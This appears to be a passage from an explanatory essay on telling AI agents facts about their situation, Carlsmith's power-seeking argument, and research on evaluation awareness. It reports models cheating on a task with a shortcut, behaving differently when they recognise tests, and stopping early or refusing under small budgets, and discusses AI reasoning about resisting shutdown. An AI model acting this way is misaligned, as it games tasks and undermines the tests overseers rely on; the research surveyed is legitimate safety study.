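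Task budgets are offered for the same model, but reaching the end of one has different consequences from filling the context window. A task budget is the amount the developer wants the agent to use, so the agent should wind down near the end. When the context window fills up, the agent can often continue, because the harness can summarise the conversation. An agent told only that 10,000 tokens remain doesn't know what happens when they run out. In 2025, Anthropic suggested telling agents in the prompt that the harness would compact their context automatically, so they should save their progress and keep working.

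Task budgets can cause early stopping too. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude may refuse a task, do a much smaller version of it or stop partway if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming. A developer can also cause early stopping by accident if the harness subtracts the tokens already used and then sends the full conversation again. The tokens are then subtracted twice, so Claude sees a smaller remaining budget than it has and finishes early.

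The evidence for early stopping comes from companies' experience with their own products, without published rates or controlled comparisons. It doesn't negate the gains Liu and colleagues measured in other models, under limits that ended the run. A developer should therefore tell the agent about a limit when reaching it will stop the work, and explain what happens then. If the harness will make more room instead, showing the count may do more harm than good.

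## The argument from industry practice to strategic awareness

Developers give agents facts about their situation for particular jobs, such as the working folder for a bug fix or the call limit for a search. If this practice also reflects a wider demand for AI that understands its own position in the world, it is relevant to a well-known argument about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Carlsmith's six premises

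*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides its argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. Each claim after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and are strategically aware.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy.
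4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

"Advanced capabilities" means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. A system has strategic awareness if the world models it plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining" power over people and their surroundings. Such a system should be able to work out, about as well as a human, what it could do with more computing power, or "what would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off".

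AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, doesn't count as strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that can write a good essay about being turned off counts only if it also uses that understanding when making its own plans.

### Why developers might build such systems

The second premise is the one industry practice could support. Carlsmith gives most weight to usefulness. He connects strategic awareness with a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and see the available routes to a goal. People who want AI to help with business, military or political strategy will want it to recognise sources of real-world power.

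He also thinks strategic awareness may come with the cheapest methods of building AI, or appear without anyone intending it. For example, training a system on huge amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep the system ignorant of its circumstances. He counts these cases as incentives too. If flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, manufacturers have an incentive to use it, even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof tables.

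Carlsmith is cautious about this argument because, in his view, people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need the same abilities as humans to do the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, operate with little understanding of the wider world. A company could also divide a chief executive's planning among several systems, with one proposing plans, another predicting earnings and a third checking that the plans are legal. None of these systems would need strategic awareness, although the combination might have it.

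His discussion of incentives contains no argument from what companies put in prompts. But someone could extend his point about usefulness in this way:

1. Developers pay to give agents facts about their situation.
2. They do so because the facts improve the agents' performance.
3. Agents with wider tasks need facts about more of their situation.
4. Developers are therefore under pressure to build AI that understands its whole situation, including who has power over it.

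Even a sound version of this argument would support only the second premise, because an AI could understand exactly how people control it without wanting to interfere.

### Why developers pay for the facts

The first step is true, but the facts often cost only a cent or two per task, so paying for them shows only that someone expected at least a small benefit.

The second step is partly false. Companies include a model's name mainly for branding and because users ask for it. A permissions message can protect the user's files and accounts, and a context file can record a team's preferences. The notice about US export controls in Claude Opus 5's prompt concerns who has power over AI systems, so it is much closer to strategic awareness than a folder name is. But Anthropic supplied it so the model could answer questions about the news.

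Sceptics can add that the measured gains are often small. Chance could largely explain the higher scores with the environment snapshot, and context files raised costs by about a fifth without clearly improving success.

Defenders have a good reply to both points. Agents look for situational facts even when nobody supplies them, which branding can't explain. Ablations may also understate how much agents depend on these facts, because agents can look up what was removed. When they couldn't, supplying the information sometimes helped a lot, as with the counter of remaining tool calls in coding tasks, although that counter came with advice.

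So performance is a reason to tell agents some facts. A fact is most likely to help if the agent's best choice depends on it, the agent doesn't already know it, and looking it up is slow or impossible.

### The value of information

Decision theory has a formula for this. The value of a piece of information is the result an agent can expect if it chooses after learning it, minus the result it can expect if it chooses now. In the form given by Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, with the notation slightly simplified:

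value = Σ p(E) × max EU(a | E) − max EU(a)

E is something the agent might learn, and p(E) is its probability. EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. EU(a | E) is the same average after the agent has learned E. "Max" means the highest average among the available actions, and Σ means the sum over the cases.

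Suppose an agent has to write a drawing program and could use a graphics library that may not be installed. If the library is installed, using it saves 10 minutes compared with writing plain code. If it is missing, the agent loses 20 minutes before falling back on plain code. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the library is installed.

If the agent has to choose now, trying the library has an expected result of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 minutes, so plain code is better, with an expected result of zero.

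If a snapshot first shows the agent whether the library is available, the agent uses it if it can and writes plain code otherwise. The expected result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 minutes, so the information is worth six minutes.

An agent that was rightly 95% sure the library was available would gain less from the snapshot. It would try the library anyway and expect to save 8.5 minutes. With the snapshot it could expect to save 9.5, so the same line would save only one more minute. Stronger models may gain less from a snapshot partly because they guess better. Telling the agent its own name would not help here, because the best choice doesn't depend on it.

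For an ideal reasoner, the value can never be negative. Let b be the action it would choose without the information. After learning E, it could still choose b, so its best option is at least as good as b in every case:

Σ p(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ Σ p(E) × EU(b | E) = EU(b) = max EU(a)

The statistician I. J. Good published this result in 1967. It means that a reasoner can't expect to be worse off for having learned something. The outcome can still be worse, because a true fact can be misleading and the reasoner can be unlucky.

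### Why true information can harm a real model

Good's proof assumes that the information is free to obtain and process, and that the reasoner is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth shows that without this certainty, a rational agent may have to turn down free and relevant information. This is true even if the agent would in fact have revised its beliefs perfectly, because the choice depends on its doubt beforehand.

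Language models do make mistakes of this kind. Suppose the agent with the drawing program tends to treat any mention of a library as a suggestion to use it, so that when it reads that the library is missing, it still tries to use it 80% of the time. The expected time saved with the snapshot is now 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 20 = −0.4 minutes. Without the snapshot, the agent would have written plain code and lost nothing, so a true and relevant fact has made it slightly worse off.

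Even text that contains no information can change a model's answers. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words, which an ideal reasoner would ignore, before questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it.

Average accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5.5's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 0.6 percentage points. But its success rate on individual questions moved up or down by 4.9 points on average, and fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. Both figures allow for the variation expected from repeated sampling. Mistral Large 3's success rate fell by 53.2 points on its worst-affected tenth. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a developer couldn't easily predict them.

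An environment snapshot is about one-fiftieth as long as the nonsense text in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that the instability tended to grow with the length of the added text and that more reasoning partly reduced it. They mostly tested models with reasoning switched off or set very low. A few lines about the computer should therefore do much less harm, but that inference doesn't extend to a long context file.

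Text that looks relevant may hurt a model's performance more than nonsense does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in tests of a model without chat training, documents on the right subject that didn't contain the answer lowered scores by 30% to 40% compared with providing no documents. The drop was only 10% after the developers trained the model on questions with irrelevant documents attached, which suggests that a model can learn to ignore text it doesn't need.

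Neth notes that Good's result also does not apply when one person decides whether someone else should learn something before acting. A developer who writes a prompt is in this position. If the developer and the model have different beliefs or aims, information that helps the model choose by its own standards can lead to a worse result by the developer's.

### From a folder name to an overseer

Understanding a situation comes in degrees, and different work calls for different amounts of it.

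| What the agent understands | Work that could need it |
|---|---|
| Which folder it is in | Fixing a failing test |
| Which actions need approval | Ordering a household's shopping |
| What a reviewer is likely to reject, and why | Installing software across a company |
| What it could do with more computing power | Running a company's servers |
| What would happen if an AI resisted being turned off | Planning a company's defence against a rogue AI |

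Defenders of the third step can point out that agents are moving down this table. Some already shop, send email and act through their users' accounts. The researcher Owain Evans, who helped create a test of situational awareness, argues in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that it would be "very hard to make complicated plans" for a system that does not understand what it is or what it can and cannot do.

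Work with a wider scope can also give an agent a practical reason to understand the people who oversee it. When a person or a second AI reviews an agent's requests, the agent will finish more jobs if it can predict which requests will be approved. The question in the fourth row of the table is close to one of Carlsmith's tests of strategic awareness, but it is routine for an agent that runs servers, where renting ten more machines would make a website faster and raise the bill.

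But these cases are still far from a general model of power. The server agent has to know how more machines would affect the website, but not how they would affect the agent's own aims. The shopping agent can combine its purchases into one order without knowing why its user wants to approve them. Even an agent that faces a reviewer may need only a rule of thumb, such as explaining why it wants network access. In most jobs, the harness enforces the limits whether or not the agent understands them.

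A wider task doesn't necessarily need one agent with a wide view, either. A company can split the work, as in Carlsmith's example of the chief executive, and give each agent only the facts it needs for its part. He also expects pressure against this, since people who check the work will slow down increasingly fast systems. The third step is therefore most convincing for jobs that consist of strategy, such as military planning or defending a network against intelligent attackers, because these jobs include modeling who has power and how they might use it. Almost none of the evidence from coding agents concerns such jobs.

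### Facts in the prompt and understanding in the weights

A fact in the prompt applies to one session. The developer can read it, correct it or leave it out, and can tell another copy of the same model something different. Understanding stored in the weights is present in every session, and editing the prompt doesn't remove it.

Sceptics can argue that prompts reduce the need for such understanding. If the harness supplies the folder, the rules and the call limit, the model doesn't have to learn to work them out. Supplying facts as needed could even keep agents useful but narrowly informed.

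A model needs a good deal of background knowledge to use a fact. The line "no network access" helps only a model that already understands networks, sandboxes and the difference between its own commands and its other tools. Stating a fact is often not enough. For example, timestamps alone did little to improve most models' judgement of when to check a fact again, but targeted training helped. Developers who want models to make better use of the facts they supply therefore have a reason to train models to understand situations.

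AI companies also have reasons to keep some knowledge from their models. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that "Some forms of situational awareness are undesirable and create risks", because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that AI companies remove details of particular training environments, tests and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam considers this technically feasible but relies mainly on conceptual arguments, and experiments are still under way. A model trained on the filtered data could still know what a sandbox is and read its current permissions in its prompt.

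Models develop some understanding of their situation without developers intending it. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research compares early and late versions of a model from one long run of reinforcement learning. The rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Some of the training meant to make OpenAI's o3 safer also at least doubled its rate. These cases support Carlsmith's point about by-products better than they support the argument from prompts, because the developers were trying to make the models more capable or safer, not more aware of tests.

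### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues tried to measure this kind of understanding in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). It contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Some questions ask for facts about the model, and others require it to act on them. In one example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the prompt contains separate instructions for AIs and non-AIs, and a model that follows the ones meant for AIs answers in German, not English. In another part of the test, Claude 3 Opus described its circumstances in its own words and correctly guessed that it was in a study of AI self-awareness, although the prompt didn't mention one.

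Researchers can run SAD with or without a situating prompt, a passage that reminds the model that it is a language model. This comes close to testing whether a true description of itself helps a model. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports results for GPT-4o and two versions with further training:

| Version of GPT-4o | Score without the prompt | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.50 |
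| Trained to predict its own behaviour | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Trained for comparison | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The prompt added three to five percentage points. That is modest for a test about the model itself, where a description should help more than in coding or research. GPT-4o is also far behind current models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

In the training experiment, at least, teaching GPT-4o one kind of self-knowledge did little for the rest. When the researchers trained it to predict its own behaviour, its score on one closely related SAD task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its overall score was no higher than that of the comparison version.

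Small changes in wording could greatly affect the results. Most leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did no better than chance at SAD's task of telling test questions from real users' messages. *Revising Stages-Oversight* simplified the wording so that models only had to classify each text. Their scores improved significantly, so the original wording had understated their ability.

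It is also unclear how far SAD measures anything beyond general ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a model may recognise a public test because it remembers the questions. The review treats the correlation as a weakness in the measurement. In the context of Carlsmith's argument, the correlation is more worrying, because it could mean that models understand more about their situation as they become generally more capable, whatever developers put in their prompts.

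### Telling tests from real use

Research since 2024 has concentrated on one part of situational awareness, whether a model can tell a test from real use. An agent's tools, prompt and surrounding files could each reveal that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. In an earlier study that the paper built on, the best result in 2025 was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents at work.

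Some of this reflects writing style rather than knowledge of a situation. In one comparison, every model found sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, whether it was judging its own company's model or another's. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise concludes that researchers should specify which kind of awareness they have measured.

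*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separates the clues in an agent's surroundings from the clues in its task. The researchers copied Claude Code's tools and the way it manages its prompt, ran ordinary programming tasks in this imitation, and asked models to tell the results from records of the institute's staff using the real product. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the researchers used the same imitation for scenarios that gave an AI the chance to sabotage safety research, all the models judged the scenarios more test-like than the real sessions.

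So a tester can copy a product's usual description of the agent's situation to keep that description from revealing that the agent is being tested. An unusual task is harder to disguise, because companies seldom give agents such work.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In the sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at identifying tests when asked. But when both models could reason first, it brought up the possibility of a test unprompted in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

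### How much the knowledge changes behaviour

Until recently, telling a model that it was being tested seemed to have little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which only five of 25 models complied noticeably more when they had reason to think that developers were watching, and in which what models said about tests in their reasoning had a limited effect on their behaviour.

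OpenAI compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look good would be expected to behave better there. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, then changed what the agents knew. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved the results substantially if the statement was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. Many agents had apparently guessed the wrong purpose and worked towards that. Facts about the situation helped when they made clear what counted as success, as a good description of any job does.

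Claude Fable 5.2 may be an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which the model was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice used one artificial task and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown. Still, a single true sentence about the agent's circumstances changed its conduct more than most environment facts have changed any agent's success rate.

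Anthropic's own measurements of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released alongside Fable 5.2, support the same conclusion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A developer with that aim has no commercial reason to make a model better at spotting tests, and has some reason to keep that knowledge from affecting the model's behavior.

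Testers are meanwhile making their tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models identified their situation as a test about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counted how often the model mentioned being tested and found a similar match between most of its safety tests and real use. It warns that this count can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.
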